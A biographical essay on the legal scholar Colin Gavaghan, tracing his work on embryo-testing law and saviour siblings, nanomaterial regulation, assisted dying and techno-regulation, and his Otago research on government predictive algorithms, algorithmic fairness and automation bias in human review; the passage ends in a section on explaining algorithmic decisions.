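# Colin Gavaghan: from medical law at Glasgow to AI and law at Otago and Bristol

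## Glasgow: legal training and the case for parental choice in embryo testing

Colin Gavaghan is a legal scholar who studies how law should deal with new technologies. He is Professor of Digital Futures at the University of Bristol, and much of his recent work concerns artificial intelligence. He began in medical law, and his first book is about how far parents should be free to choose between embryos.

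Gavaghan earned a law degree (LLB) and a PhD at the University of Glasgow and held his first academic job there, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Colin Gavaghan*. Glasgow appointed him Lecturer in Medical Law in or shortly before 1998 and awarded his doctorate in 2004. His book *Defending the Genetic Supermarket* came out in 2007. In 2009 he moved to New Zealand as the first holder of a chair in law and emerging technologies at the University of Otago, where he led a four-year project on AI in government and employment. He joined New Zealand's Digital Council, which advises the government, in 2020 and became the first chair of a police expert panel on new technology in 2021. He took up his post at Bristol in 2023.

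He wrote his thesis, *Regulating the genetic supermarket* (2004), under Sheila McLean, and the book follows much the same course. Both take their name from a footnote in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974) by the philosopher Robert Nozick. As Gavaghan explained in *Deregulating the Genetic Supermarket* (2000), Nozick imagined a market that would meet prospective parents' specifications, within certain moral limits, so that no central authority would decide what future people should be like. By the early 2000s, couples in Britain were asking clinics for something close to this.

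### Embryo testing and the British rules

They wanted preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD). A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), removes a single cell from each, tests the cells for a genetic trait, and implants an embryo with the result the parents want. PGD does not change any embryo's genes.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 banned creating or using an embryo in the UK without a licence, and set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to grant licences. The Act did not mention preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD). It allowed the HFEA to license "treatment services", meaning services to help women carry children, and a good deal of later litigation was about how broadly to interpret that phrase. In 2001 a working party of the HFEA and the Human Genetics Commission recommended PGD only where the embryo had a significant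 risk of a serious genetic condition. The HFEA also refused to let parents choose a child's sex.

A condition had to be "serious" to qualify for testing, but there was no fixed list. The HFEA's code of practice told clinics to take the parents' own view of seriousness into account, according to a commentary on later draft legislation published by the Progress Educational Trust, the charity that runs the newsletter *BioNews*. *HFEA widens its criteria for preimplantation genetic diagnosis* (Dyer, 2006) reported that clinics could previously test for conditions present at birth, such as cystic fibrosis, and for a few early cancers that about 90% of children with the mutation would develop. In May 2006 the HFEA changed the threshold by extending testing to inherited cancer susceptibility, where a person with the gene might never fall ill.

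### The presumption for parents

Gavaghan made an early version of his case in *Off-The-Peg Offspring in the Genetic Supermarket*, a 1998 article about *Gattaca*, a film set in a future where parents pick embryos by genetic profile. He started from John Stuart Mill's view that people are usually better judges of their own interests than anyone else is. He argued that a law that stops people acting on that judgement harms them, if only slightly, so a ban on PGD that protected nobody would do more harm than good. Anyone who wants a ban would have to name somebody whom PGD harms, and Gavaghan considered who that might be.

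In *Defending the Genetic Supermarket* (2007), Gavaghan uses the same structure of argument. He starts with a presumption in favour of reproductive choice, because decisions about having children matter so much to the people who make them, and says the state must offer "a plausible justification" before it interferes. Eva Asscher, a researcher at Tilburg University, reviewed the book for the journal *SCRIPTed* in 2008. She understood this standard to require evidence of serious harm to others, and read the whole argument as one about human rights.

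He was not recommending PGD. He wrote that he would be content if nobody ever used it to choose a child's sex or sexual orientation, but that disapproving of a choice falls far short of justifying a ban on it. This neutrality set him apart from the bioethicists John Harris and Julian Savulescu, who hold that parents have a moral duty, though not a legal one, to have the best children possible. He thought it odd to cite eugenics in support of tighter regulation, since the worst eugenic abuses happened when states overrode individual choice. That seems right about coercion, but it does less to answer the fear that thousands of free choices will all select for the same traits, a worry he had reported in 1998.

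Gavaghan's position on laissez-faire, or at least his description of it, shifted between the thesis and the book. He examined the merits of a "laissez faire" approach in the thesis, but in the book he denied that being pro-choice amounts to laissez-faire, because people who cannot afford a test have no real choice about it. Asscher worried about talk that pairs choice with responsibility, because support for parents who decline testing may dwindle if society holds them responsible for a disability they could have avoided. She accepted that this was not Gavaghan's idea of choice, but thought he should have said so.

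### Who could PGD harm?

Gavaghan argued that embryo testing does not harm the embryos, even though a clinic discards most of them, because only a being that is or has been conscious can have interests, and an eight-cell embryo has never been conscious. He made a similar argument about the children who might have existed had their parents chosen differently. When an opponent in a debate told him that such children "wither on the vine", he replied that there was no vine and nobody on it.

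Children who do result from PGD have interests like anyone else's. In considering those interests, Gavaghan relied on the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons*. If a deaf couple choose an embryo that will become a deaf child, that child's only alternative was never to exist. A hearing child would have been a different person, from a different sperm and egg. The choice therefore leaves the deaf child worse off only if life with deafness is worse than no life at all, which hardly anyone believes. Gavaghan granted in his thesis that children of PGD might carry burdens that other children escape, such as their parents' inflated expectations, but he denied that these would outweigh the benefit of being alive.

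Many people find this conclusion hard to accept, and Asscher reports that Gavaghan acknowledged this. A more serious limit is that the argument covers only selection. If a clinic altered an embryo's genes, arguably the same child would exist either way, and that child could be worse off for the alteration. Gavaghan set genetic modification aside because it was not yet possible. Asscher thought this restriction reasonable in itself, but objected that the critics Gavaghan quotes in his first chapter were attacking designer children in the widest sense, so he had not really defended the genetic supermarket they had in mind. This is probably her most damaging point, because so much of the book rests on non-identity.

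### Saviour siblings

Gavaghan applied the argument to real cases in *'Designer donors'?* (2004), an article on two families who each wanted a child whose umbilical cord blood could treat an older brother.

Zain Hashmi had beta thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that can cut life expectancy to about twenty-five years. His parents asked to have embryos tested for the disease and for a tissue match with Zain (tissue typing). The HFEA agreed in principle in December 2001. Josephine Quintavalle of the pressure group Comment on Reproductive Ethics challenged the decision in court, arguing that finding a donor for Zain was not part of helping his mother carry a child. She won in the High Court in 2002 but lost in the Court of Appeal in 2003. The appeal judges reasoned that a woman's unwillingness to risk having a sick child can prevent pregnancy just as a physical obstacle can, and that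 Mrs Hashmi's wish for a tissue match could do the same.

Gavaghan doubted this reasoning, although he favoured the outcome. He accepted that the Act permitted screening for disease, since Parliament had expressly allowed research into detecting gene abnormalities and was unlikely to have allowed the research while forbidding the test. But he found nothing in the Act or its background papers about tissue typing. He also argued that a couple who cannot guarantee a tissue match have nothing wrong with them, so applying the word "treatment" to them was a stretch. The House of Lords disagreed with him on the law and unanimously upheld the HFEA's power in 2005. The BMJ's *Law lords give the go ahead for creation of "saviour siblings"* reported that the judges thought the HFEA's discretion wide enough even for selection on social grounds, though they did not expect it to grant such a licence. The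 judges did not address the ethical questions, as the Progress Educational Trust's *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means* noted, and most of Gavaghan's complaint was about the ethics.

He directed it at the HFEA's treatment of the Whitakers. Their son Charlie had Diamond Blackfan anaemia, which also required repeated transfusions, but a spontaneous mutation had caused his case. A new baby would be at no special risk, so the only reason to test embryos was to find a tissue match. The HFEA refused in August 2002, against the advice of its own ethics committee, because it considered tissue typing alone contrary to the welfare of the child.

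Gavaghan could not find an important difference between the two families' cases. In both, the tissue test was for somebody else's benefit. If Parfit is right, the disease test does not benefit the child who is born either, because that child could not have existed with the disease. The HFEA might have argued that removing a cell could injure an embryo and that only a disease test justified the risk. The non-identity argument would not answer that objection, since a clinic could implant the same embryo without testing it. But the only reason Gavaghan found in the minutes was the psychological burden of being an "engineered" match, and a sibling who happened to match would face the same expectation to donate.

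The ethics committee had also invoked Kant's principle that people must be treated as ends in themselves. It had advised against testing where the sick person was a parent, because this seemed to replace concern for another with concern for oneself. Gavaghan replied that Kant objected to treating someone *merely* as a means, and that parents have children for many reasons of their own. What counts is how they treat the child afterwards. He added that a healthy woman who goes through IVF and pregnancy to save her husband is hardly selfish. A donor might be created for a sibling with an inherited disease, a sibling whose disease is not inherited, or a parent. Either all three cases violate the principle or none does, and he thought none did. He admitted that his reading of the Kantian literature was superficial, but the committee's position is inconsistent however one reads Kant.

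The Whitakers went to a clinic in Chicago and had a matching son, Jamie, in June 2003. The regulator supported the Hashmis, but their attempt ended in a miscarriage, according to The Independent's *Lords lifts final legal barrier to 'saviour siblings'*.

### The expressivist objection

Some opponents of PGD are less concerned with the child than with people who already live with the condition. Their argument, known as the expressivist objection, is that selecting against a disability sends disabled people the message that it would be better if they did not exist. In 1998 Gavaghan was rather impatient with it. He observed that everyone owes their existence to choices their ancestors never had, and said it was hard to sympathise with activists who seemed to want parents to keep adding to the number of disabled people. By the time of *Right Problem, Wrong Solution* (2006), an article prompted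 by the HFEA's consultation on cancer genes, he took the worry seriously but disputed the remedy.

Gavaghan's fullest short statement of the case for parental choice is *Embryo testing why drawing lines risks devaluing the disabled*, a March 2007 commentary in the Progress Educational Trust's *BioNews*. The HFEA's chair, Suzi Leather, had reassured the public that testing would extend only to "sufficiently serious" conditions. Quintavalle had called the message to disabled people offensive, and Gavaghan, who disagreed with her about almost everything else, feared she had a point. He argued that if letting parents screen for disabilities insults disabled people, forbidding every other kind of screening makes the insult worse, because the regulator has then singled out their lives as the ones to avoid.

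Gavaghan argued that the HFEA's decision to allow the Hashmis' tests but refuse the Whitakers' made sense only if it believed the disease test was good for the future Hashmi child. But the alternative for a child with thalassaemia was not to be born. The decision therefore implied to Zain and everyone else with the disease that they would have been better off unborn. He thought a total ban would not help, because it would only produce a new generation who worried that they would not exist if PGD had been legal. If the HFEA let parents test for any trait, it could say that it valued reproductive choice and took no view on which lives were worth having.

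Asscher thought this was among the strongest parts of the book. David King of the campaign group Human Genetics Alert, who is disabled, disagreed. In the Progress Educational Trust's *Preimplantation genetic diagnosis and slippery slopes*, published two months after Gavaghan's commentary, he agreed that official approval of selection is hurtful but called it "a perverse conclusion" to remove all the restrictions. He thought that allowing selection against milder conditions sends a worse message, because it suggests that society regards disabled people in general as a burden. He wanted PGD to be allowed for far fewer conditions, and disabled people to have more say over which ones.

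The two men disagree about who sends the message. Gavaghan has a good answer to the claim that the *state* ranks lives, at least where a regulator justifies a test by the child's own welfare. His answer is weaker if the hurt comes from what parents do. Under a neutral law, most parents might still screen out the same conditions, and a disabled person could draw the same conclusion from that as from an HFEA notice. Gavaghan's fallback in the book is that hurt feelings do not generally justify restricting other people's freedom, but this is unlikely to reassure someone who takes King's view.

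Disabled people might also suffer more tangible harms, such as less political influence or more prejudice, if there were fewer of them. Gavaghan called the claim about prejudice plausible but unsubstantiated. Asscher cited some supporting evidence from societies where reconstructive surgery is the norm and people with disfigurements face more discrimination. Gavaghan argued for fighting the discrimination and leaving the choice with parents. In 1998 he had drawn a comparison with thalidomide, the drug that caused limb defects, arguing that nobody would keep prescribing it so that existing survivors had more company.

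### Justice and regulation

If only wealthy parents can afford preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), their children may gain a genetic advantage on top of their social ones. Gavaghan took this objection seriously, particularly the writer George Monbiot's version of it. He replied that PGD is at worst one example of unfairness, and that restricting it would not solve the deeper problem of unearned genetic luck. He was willing to consider public subsidy.

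Subsidising embryo tests would bring back a problem Gavaghan had just avoided. A health service that will not pay for every test has to decide which traits merit public money, which means listing the conditions it considers serious enough to avoid. Gavaghan saw this himself. Funding tests for every trait would be expensive, and funding none would exclude the people he wanted to include. Asscher concluded that Gavaghan could not easily solve this justice problem without compromising his earlier arguments, and hoped for a follow-up study.

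She also found little in the book about how anyone would run such a system. Gavaghan discussed UK regulation mainly to show its incoherence, and she objected that regulators can rarely derive rules from a single ethical outlook because they must consider elections and public opinion. Events in 2007 tended to support her, when the government's draft Human Tissue and Embryos Bill kept the requirement of a serious condition but dropped the instruction to consider what the parents thought serious.

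## The Otago centre for law and emerging technologies

Gavaghan's post at Otago grew out of a research project on genetics. The New Zealand Law Foundation, an independent charitable trust that funds legal research, had spent NZ$2,519,184 on the Human Genome Research Project, in which Otago's law faculty studied reproductive technologies, newborn screening and genetic tests on children. Afterwards the Law Foundation gave another NZ$1.5 million to endow a chair and a research centre, according to its *New Technologies*. The research centre became the New Zealand Law Foundation Centre for Law and Policy in Emerging Technologies, and Gavaghan was its first director.

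The Law Foundation hoped the Centre would encourage a framework for evaluating new technologies systematically and build the country's legal and policy expertise. The Centre covered biotechnology, nanotechnology, neurotechnology and the internet, and the University of Otago described it as the only research centre of its kind in New Zealand.

The University of Bristol says Gavaghan moved to New Zealand in 2009 to take up the chair, while the University of Otago's *Our people* dates his time as chair and director from 2010 to 2022. Both could be right if he arrived before the Centre opened, since a report he co-wrote calls the Centre "newly established" in March 2010. Bristol also says he spent thirteen years in Dunedin before joining Bristol in 2023, which fits either date.

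### Nanomaterials

One of the Centre's earliest commissions was about nanotechnology, not genetics. In March 2010 the Ministry of Research, Science and Technology asked it whether New Zealand's laws were adequate to regulate manufactured nanomaterials. These are materials deliberately made with at least one dimension between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres (a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide). Substances can behave differently at that scale, so a rule written for ordinary silver may not suit silver nanoparticles.

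Gavaghan and Moore (2011), in *A Review of the Adequacy of New Zealand's Regulatory Systems*, followed the method of an earlier Monash University study of Australian law. They concluded that no area of regulation needed wholesale change. Rules that worked for conventional products would mostly work for nanomaterials, but existing weaknesses would also carry over.

They found several possible gaps and sorted them by what it would take to close them. If a statute did not cover nanomaterials at all, Parliament would presumably have to amend it. If a regulator had interpreted a statute narrowly, the regulator could change its policy. In other cases the rules were adequate, but nobody was following or enforcing them. For example, manufacturers were supposed to notify the Environmental Risk Management Authority (ERMA) of cosmetics containing nanomaterials, but until recently most seemed to have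 ignored this requirement.

Perhaps the most important gap was uncertainty about whether the nanoscale version of an existing substance counted as new. Under the hazardous substances legislation, a nanoscale version needed its own safety assessment only if its hazards differed from those of the ordinary version. Many foods needed assessment before sale only if they met the legal definition of a "novel food". ERMA regulated hazardous substances but not manufactured articles, so a washing machine designed to produce silver nanoparticles, a potentially hazardous substance, might escape rules that would apply to a product containing them. Gavaghan and Moore thought distinctions like this fairly arbitrary.

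They offered options rather than recommendations. ERMA could require companies to notify it of nanoscale versions of existing substances, as it already did for cosmetics. The food regulator could state clearly that every food containing manufactured nanomaterials must go to it or its advisory committee. Labelling divided the people they consulted more than any other issue, and they explained how a regulator could require it but did not say whether one should. Their caution is understandable, because the ministry had asked them to set out the law and leave policy alone, but it also made the review easy to shelve.

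The most interesting part of the review covers what regulators should do when there is little evidence of harm. The legislation required ERMA to be cautious when the science was uncertain, but ERMA thought this gave it no power to act on "suspicions but little or no evidence". Gavaghan and Moore pointed out that scientific uncertainty often consists of just such suspicions. They suggested borrowing a rule from criminal law. Anyone objecting to a nanomaterial would first have to produce some evidence of risk, and the manufacturer would then have to prove that the risk was unfounded or under control.

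In his work on embryo testing, Gavaghan had put the whole burden of proof on those who wanted a ban. He had not necessarily changed his mind, because a toxic particle can injure workers and bystanders who never chose to use it, and he had argued that PGD harms nobody in that way.

The review's practical effect is hard to trace. The Sustainability Council's *New Zealand Workplaces are not Nanosafe*, an undated page by a campaign group, complained that the government had done nothing to protect workers. It also said the review had found that health and safety laws gave them "little or no protection", which is much stronger than the review's executive summary. Ten years after the review, Kihara (2021), an intern with the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor, was again comparing New Zealand's nanomaterial rules with those of other countries.

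### Debating in public

Much of the Centre's other work was hosting debate. A 2011 conference, The Future of Fairness, was about how emerging technologies affect ideas of fairness and justice. Other events dealt with WikiLeaks, the challenge that neuroscience poses to law, and the government's proposals on cyberbullying. Genetics remained central, and the Centre's blog and Facebook page hosted a long-running debate about prenatal screening for Down's syndrome. Gavaghan asked whether parents should be able to screen for a mere propensity to heart disease or cancer, a question he had written about in Britain when the HFEA consulted on cancer genes.

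He did this in public for two reasons. He told the New Zealand Law Foundation that too many of these discussions took place behind paywalls and in academic journals, where most of the people affected would never see them. He also worried about fragmentation, with lawyers looking at a problem from one side and doctors from another. Otago had plenty of doctors, neuroscientists and philosophers for a small centre to work with, which helped.

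Because the Centre was small, it tried to concentrate on a few subjects where it could be useful. "There is a danger in having a little to say about a lot," Gavaghan said. The same Law Foundation profile mentions performance-enhancing drugs as well as all the subjects above, so limiting the Centre's work must have been difficult.

### Assisted dying and assisted reproduction

Gavaghan also kept working in medical law, most visibly in the case of Lecretia Seales, a lawyer with an inoperable brain tumour. In March 2015 she went to court to establish whether her doctor could lawfully help her die. According to the High Court of New Zealand's judgment in *Seales v Attorney-General* (2015), she asked for a declaration that her doctor would not commit murder or manslaughter by giving her a fatal drug. She also asked for a declaration that her doctor could supply a drug for her to take herself without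 committing the crime of assisting suicide, which carries up to fourteen years in prison. Both depended on her being a competent adult who clearly consented and whose terminal illness caused suffering she found intolerable.

If the court refused, she wanted it to declare the criminal law inconsistent with the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990. She relied on the rights not to be deprived of life and not to suffer cruel, degrading or disproportionately severe treatment.

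Gavaghan was one of 36 witnesses in the case and gave evidence for Seales. According to *Seales v Attorney-General*, a summary of the evidence on a website supporting her cause, he discussed the end-of-life practices that New Zealand doctors already accepted and whether there was a sound ethical basis for treating aid in dying differently. He concluded that "there is no ethical distinction" between them.

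He then replied to the Attorney-General's witnesses, who were concerned about pressure on patients, hidden depression and doubtful competence. He argued that doctors already had to guard against these dangers in other end-of-life decisions and could consult a specialist if they were unsure. He also cited two Canadian inquiries that had not found the abuses predicted in "slippery slope" arguments in countries where aid in dying was legal. In his view, respect for autonomy means little if others can override a competent patient's wishes.

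The law makes a distinction based on intention where Gavaghan saw no ethical one. Justice David Collins explained that, under the principle of double effect, a doctor may give pain relief that foreseeably shortens a patient's life, provided the aim is to relieve suffering and the treatment is reasonable for that purpose. But if a doctor unlawfully and deliberately kills a patient, the patient's consent is no defence. The judge acknowledged that ethicists have questioned each of the conditions of double effect. But the court had to decide what the Crimes Act 1961 meant, and Parliament can make a legal distinction even if it is ethically weak.

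Collins accepted that palliative care cannot relieve suffering in every case, and called Seales's application rational and intellectually rigorous, but he refused all the declarations. He held that the case engaged her right not to be deprived of life but that the law did not breach it, and that the right against cruel treatment did not apply to her circumstances. Scoop's *Judgment* (2015) reproduces his conclusion, which repeated that only Parliament could make the changes she wanted. Seales was deteriorating quickly, so he told the parties the outcome on 2 June, before issuing his full reasons. She died on 5 June, the day the judgment became public.

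Collins declined to stretch the statute. Gavaghan thought the appeal judges in the Hashmi case had stretched one to reach their decision, although he liked the result. He returned to the legal question the following year in an article with Andrew Geddis, *Aid in Dying in New Zealand* (2016), which examined whether either form of help that Seales sought would be a crime.

Parliament eventually passed the End of Life Choice Act 2019, but made it subject to a referendum. Before the vote, a national hospice organisation asked the High Court to clarify parts of the Act, as the case note *Hospice New Zealand v Attorney-General* (2020) describes. Voters approved the Act in October 2020, and it came into force in November 2021.

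By then Gavaghan was helping to make policy on the subject of his first book. According to his profile for the Novel Beings network, he joined the Advisory Committee on Assisted Reproductive Technology in 2017 and later became its deputy chair. The committee advises the Minister of Health and formulates policy on reproductive technologies. After years of criticising the HFEA for drawing incoherent lines, he now had to help decide where the lines should go. This work presumably changed how he saw Asscher's objection to his book, that regulators can rarely work from a single ethical outlook.

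### Rules built into technology

The Centre also studied "pre-crime" measures, which aim to prevent crime by responding more to what people might do than to what they have done. One example is preventive detention. Gavaghan, Jeanne Snelling and John McMillan wrote a report on its use in New Zealand in 2014. One of the Centre's honours students had written in 2013 about using brain scans to predict who is dangerous.

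A subtler way to prevent crime than detention is to design the world so that people cannot break the rules. In *Lex Machina*, Gavaghan (2017) called devices that do this "techno-regulatory mechanisms". His examples included an ignition lock that stops a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, a government filter that blocks websites containing child abuse images, and the metal spikes that appeared outside a London apartment block in 2014 to keep homeless people from sleeping there. He took from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword the idea that ordinary law appeals to our morals or self-interest, telling us what we ought not to do, whereas these devices change what we can do.

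This is attractive because if a device prevents a crime, there is no victim and nobody to punish. Gavaghan admitted that as a "more-or-less liberal lawyer" he still found the trend troubling, but he wanted to know whether his unease was justified or just a dislike of new things. He had approached objections to embryo testing in much the same way.

Some of the unease survived, partly because a rule that nobody can break is dangerous in an emergency. In *Police v Coll*, a New Zealand court excused a drunk driver who was rushing a badly bleeding friend to hospital. A breath-test ignition lock would have prevented the trip. Design can also impose a restriction without anyone having to defend it. If car makers fitted these locks as standard, it would look like a commercial decision and might escape the scrutiny that a new law would get. If the London building's owners had planted a flowerbed instead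 of installing spikes, few people would have noticed that homeless people had lost a place to sleep.

He was less convinced by the argument that people need the freedom to do wrong in order to be good, since a world without drunk driving would still offer plenty of opportunities for virtue. He also thought the writer Evgeny Morozov underestimated human ingenuity when he feared that perfect enforcement would leave no room for civil disobedience. For example, protesters had quickly sabotaged the London spikes.

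Gavaghan proposed four questions about any such device. Can people see it working? Does it leave room for emergencies or for challenging a mistake? Does it enforce a rule people have already agreed on democratically? Is it more intrusive or degrading than ordinary enforcement? These questions are probably the closest his Otago work outside AI came to the framework the Law Foundation had asked for, though they cover only one kind of technology.

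The ignition lock does fairly well on these questions. It is impossible to miss and enforces an existing law, although it leaves limited room for emergencies. The web filter is among the least worrying because it tells users when it has blocked a page and they can challenge the decision, though this depends on trusting the officials who keep the list secret. The Mosquito, a device that drives teenagers away with a high-pitched noise most adults cannot hear, does badly because its targets may not know what is causing their discomfort, and it affects them whether or not they have done anything wrong.

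Surprisingly, the spikes do reasonably well on the checklist. They are ugly and obvious, they protect private property, and they are unlikely to hurt anyone. Many readers will think the checklist misses the point if the spikes can do this well. Gavaghan answers that it covers only what is distinctive about enforcing rules through technology, and that whether a rule is cruel or worthwhile is a separate question. That is fair, but it limits what the checklist can do. Visibility also helps only if somebody with influence objects to what they see, and homeless people usually have very little influence.

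Gavaghan was already thinking about algorithms when the article came out in 2017, the year Otago announced the AI and Law Project. He considered them closely related to these devices and noted their growing influence over jobs, loans, bail, sentencing and parole. He drew on the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who complained in *Weapons of Math Destruction* that people cannot appeal to an algorithm or reason with it.

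One remedy is to have a human review the decision. Gavaghan thought this could be an important safeguard where the stakes are high, but doubted it was realistic for every decision, because reviewing the case of everyone who disliked their result would remove much of the efficiency that made algorithms attractive. The European Union's recent General Data Protection Regulation included a similar safeguard, a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Gavaghan noted that other scholars already doubted it would work.

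## The turn to AI: government algorithms and work

In January 2017 the New Zealand Law Foundation announced a three-year study of artificial intelligence and the law, led by Gavaghan. He ran this AI and Law Project at Otago with Alistair Knott, a computer scientist, and James Maclaurin, a philosopher. The foundation's *Major new study to tackle artificial intelligence law and policy* (2017) put the grant at NZ$400,000, and the figure had risen to NZ$432,217 by the time of the University of Otago's *Regulator needed to avoid risks in government AI use* (2019).

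The team started with four subjects: responsibility, transparency, job losses and "machine morality". Machine morality covered questions like the one raised when Mercedes said its driverless cars would protect their occupants ahead of pedestrians. Gavaghan pointed out that we forgive human drivers for bad snap decisions, but a programmer can set the rule calmly and in advance.

He was already worried about crime prediction. Police in many American cities used PredPol, software that predicts where and when crimes are likely, and some American courts used software to predict who would reoffend. Gavaghan accepted that predictions about dangerousness matter and should be as accurate as possible. But he told the New Zealand Law Foundation that these technologies have "a veneer of objectivity", because people think machines can't be biased, even though humans set their parameters. Companies often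 keep those parameters secret, so a prediction can be harder to challenge than a judge's or police officer's decision.

### Predictive algorithms in government

The team published its first report, *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand*, in May 2019, with two more authors, the philosopher and lawyer John Zerilli and the human rights specialist Joy Liddicoat. Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues (2019) covered only the public sector. They thought regulating companies such as Google and Facebook was more urgent but would take international agreements, whereas a government could change its own departments fairly quickly.

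They wrote about regulating predictive algorithms rather than "AI" as such, because nobody agrees on what "AI" covers. Predictive algorithms estimate something unknown about a person from things that are known. An algorithm learns the relationship from a training set of past cases. For example, it could learn from many people's heights and weights to guess someone's weight from their height. The unknown thing can be in the past or present as well as the future, so a tool that estimates whether a tax return is fraudulent also makes a prediction. The definition covers both neural networks and the actuarial tables that insurers have used since the eighteenth century.

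New Zealand's best-established example was RoC*RoI, which stands for risk of reconviction multiplied by risk of reimprisonment. Government psychologists developed it in the mid-1990s. It applies logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of an outcome, to facts such as a person's sex, how many sentences they have served and how long they have spent out of prison since the age of 13. Judges have seen the scores in pre-sentence reports, and the Parole Board has seen them too. The scores have also influenced who qualifies for rehabilitation programmes.

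Outsiders knew little about how many such tools the government had until October 2018, when Stats NZ and the Department of Internal Affairs published the *Algorithm Assessment Report*. They listed 32 algorithms in 14 agencies and claimed that all of them clearly benefited the public. But they also found inconsistent procedures among the agencies and little or no evidence that agencies had consulted the Māori people whom the algorithms affected.

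A police checklist showed the limits of rules based on the type of technology. Officers fill in the Youth Offending Risk Screening Tool and add up the score by hand, so it is not a predictive algorithm. An outside reviewer had found it reliable for managing young offenders' cases, but before the 2017 election the National Party proposed using it to help decide who should go to a boot camp. Critics objected that it scored young people partly on their friends and families, and that several questions were proxies for being Māori. Gavaghan and colleagues concluded that rules should often depend on what an agency does with a tool, however simple it is.

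### Accuracy, bias and privacy

The team wanted independent and public checks on how accurate these tools are. Courts in Washington, D.C. used one risk assessment system for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it, apparently because people assumed somebody had validated it.

The kind of mistake a tool makes also matters. Adjusting it to produce fewer false positives (flagging someone wrongly) usually produces more false negatives (missing someone it should have flagged), and vice versa. An agency offering rehabilitation might tolerate more false positives than a court deciding guilt. The team rejected the common assumption that tools for helping people need less scrutiny than tools for punishing them. If a tool is inaccurate enough, many people who need help will never get it.

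Bias is harder to deal with, partly because there is more than one reasonable definition of fairness. The best-known dispute is about COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 42% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Among those who scored seven, for example, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants reoffended.

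Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people in each of two groups, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffended | 45 | 15 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend | 15 | 5 |
| Not flagged, but reoffended | 10 | 20 |
| Not flagged, and did not reoffend | 30 | 60 |

The tool is right 75% of the time in both groups, whether it flags people or clears them. But it wrongly flags 15 of the 45 people in group A who never reoffend, or one in three, compared with 5 of 65 in group B, or one in thirteen. The rates differ because more people in group A reoffend, so the tool flags more people in that group. Unless the two groups reoffend at the same rate, an imperfect tool cannot meet both definitions of fairness, which are equally accurate predictions and equal rates of wrongful flagging. Gavaghan and colleagues said agencies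 should decide which kind of fairness suits each use.

The example assumes the reoffending rates are accurate, which may be a mistake. If police have watched one group more closely, its members will have longer criminal records, and a tool that learns from those records will rate those people as riskier. PredPol could make this worse over time, because officers find more crime where the software sends them, and their reports then feed back into it.

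Removing race from the data does not solve the problem. RoC*RoI originally included ethnicity, but after people objected, the Department of Corrections re-examined it in 2003 and reduced its effect to zero. The department could keep the tool just as accurate by adjusting the other variables, but only because they were so closely correlated with ethnicity. Emily Keddell, one of the academics who commented on drafts of the team's report, had warned that every other variable would over-identify Māori as high risk.

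Algorithms can also be fairer than the people they assist. The team cited a study of stop-and-search in New York, in which a statistical model identified almost as many concealed weapons as police officers did, with far fewer people searched and less bias against black and Hispanic people. They warned against comparing algorithms with "notionally perfect" human decision-makers.

Machine learning depends on reusing data, which conflicts with the principle in privacy law that organisations should collect data for a particular purpose. Agencies can infer things a person never disclosed, and it was unclear how far New Zealand law protected those inferences. The team wanted agencies to be more specific about why they collect personal information. They also asked Parliament to consider a right to "reasonable inferences" and suggested better protection against re-identifying people from anonymised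 data.

### The human in the loop

Keeping a human in the loop is a popular safeguard, and the 2018 stocktake strongly emphasised it. In *Lex Machina*, Gavaghan had doubted that this was realistic for every decision. In 2019 the team raised a more serious objection, that the reviewer may simply agree with the machine. This applies even when an agency can afford a reviewer for every case.

This argument comes from decades of research on pilots, drivers and other people who work with automated systems. When automation works well, the operator's job changes from doing a task to watching a machine do it, which people do badly. They stop checking (automation complacency), or they trust the machine over other evidence, including their own senses (automation bias). Experts are about as vulnerable as novices, and training does little to help.

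The team called this the control problem. It gets worse as the machine improves, because people stay alert when a tool fails often but relax when it is nearly always right, and then they miss the rare mistake. The problem goes away only when the machine is so much better than a person that it hardly matters whether anyone is checking.

Much of this evidence is about vehicles and industrial control, so applying it to officials and judges is partly guesswork. The team's closest example was from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where caseworkers use software to help decide which reports of child abuse to follow up. The writer Virginia Eubanks found that the caseworkers were tempted to change their own risk estimates to match the software's.

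A human in the loop could therefore be an ineffective safeguard. Gavaghan told the University of Otago there was a real danger that it "will just offer false reassurance". The team thought a rule that allowed rubber-stamping might be worse than no rule. Rubber-stamping could also be unlawful. When Parliament gives an official a power to decide, the official generally has to exercise it personally, and one who adopts an algorithm's answer without thinking may have handed the decision over.

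Gavaghan and his co-authors did not want to remove people altogether. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema tonight, and pointed out that the prediction is worthless if you know they have just broken a leg. In *Belcher*, a case about supervising an offender after release, New Zealand's Court of Appeal similarly observed that the man's risk scores would presumably no longer apply if an accident had left him tetraplegic. But Meehl is better known for showing that formulas often predict better than experts do. In *Peta*, where someone had miscalculated a risk score by hand, the same court said it wanted only electronically scored results of that test in future.

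The team preferred to divide up the work. A machine would handle the parts of a task that it clearly does better than people, and people would handle the rest, so that nobody had to supervise the machine. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the state accident insurer, was already doing something like this. In 2018 it introduced a system to approve straightforward claims automatically, which it expected to be about 90% of all claims. The system refers the others to staff and cannot decline a claim itself.

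This is harder with predictions about reoffending, where the tools are often not very good. In one study, groups of non-experts with only basic information outperformed COMPAS. For cases like these, the team suggested that decision-makers form their own view before looking at the algorithm's prediction. They admitted that nobody yet knew how well this would work.

### Should algorithms explain themselves better than people do?

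New Zealanders affected by an official decision already had a right to written reasons under the Official Information Act 1982, and the High Court had held that the reasons must be understandable. Giving understandable reasons is difficult with a deep neural network, because even its developers cannot trace exactly how it reached a particular result.

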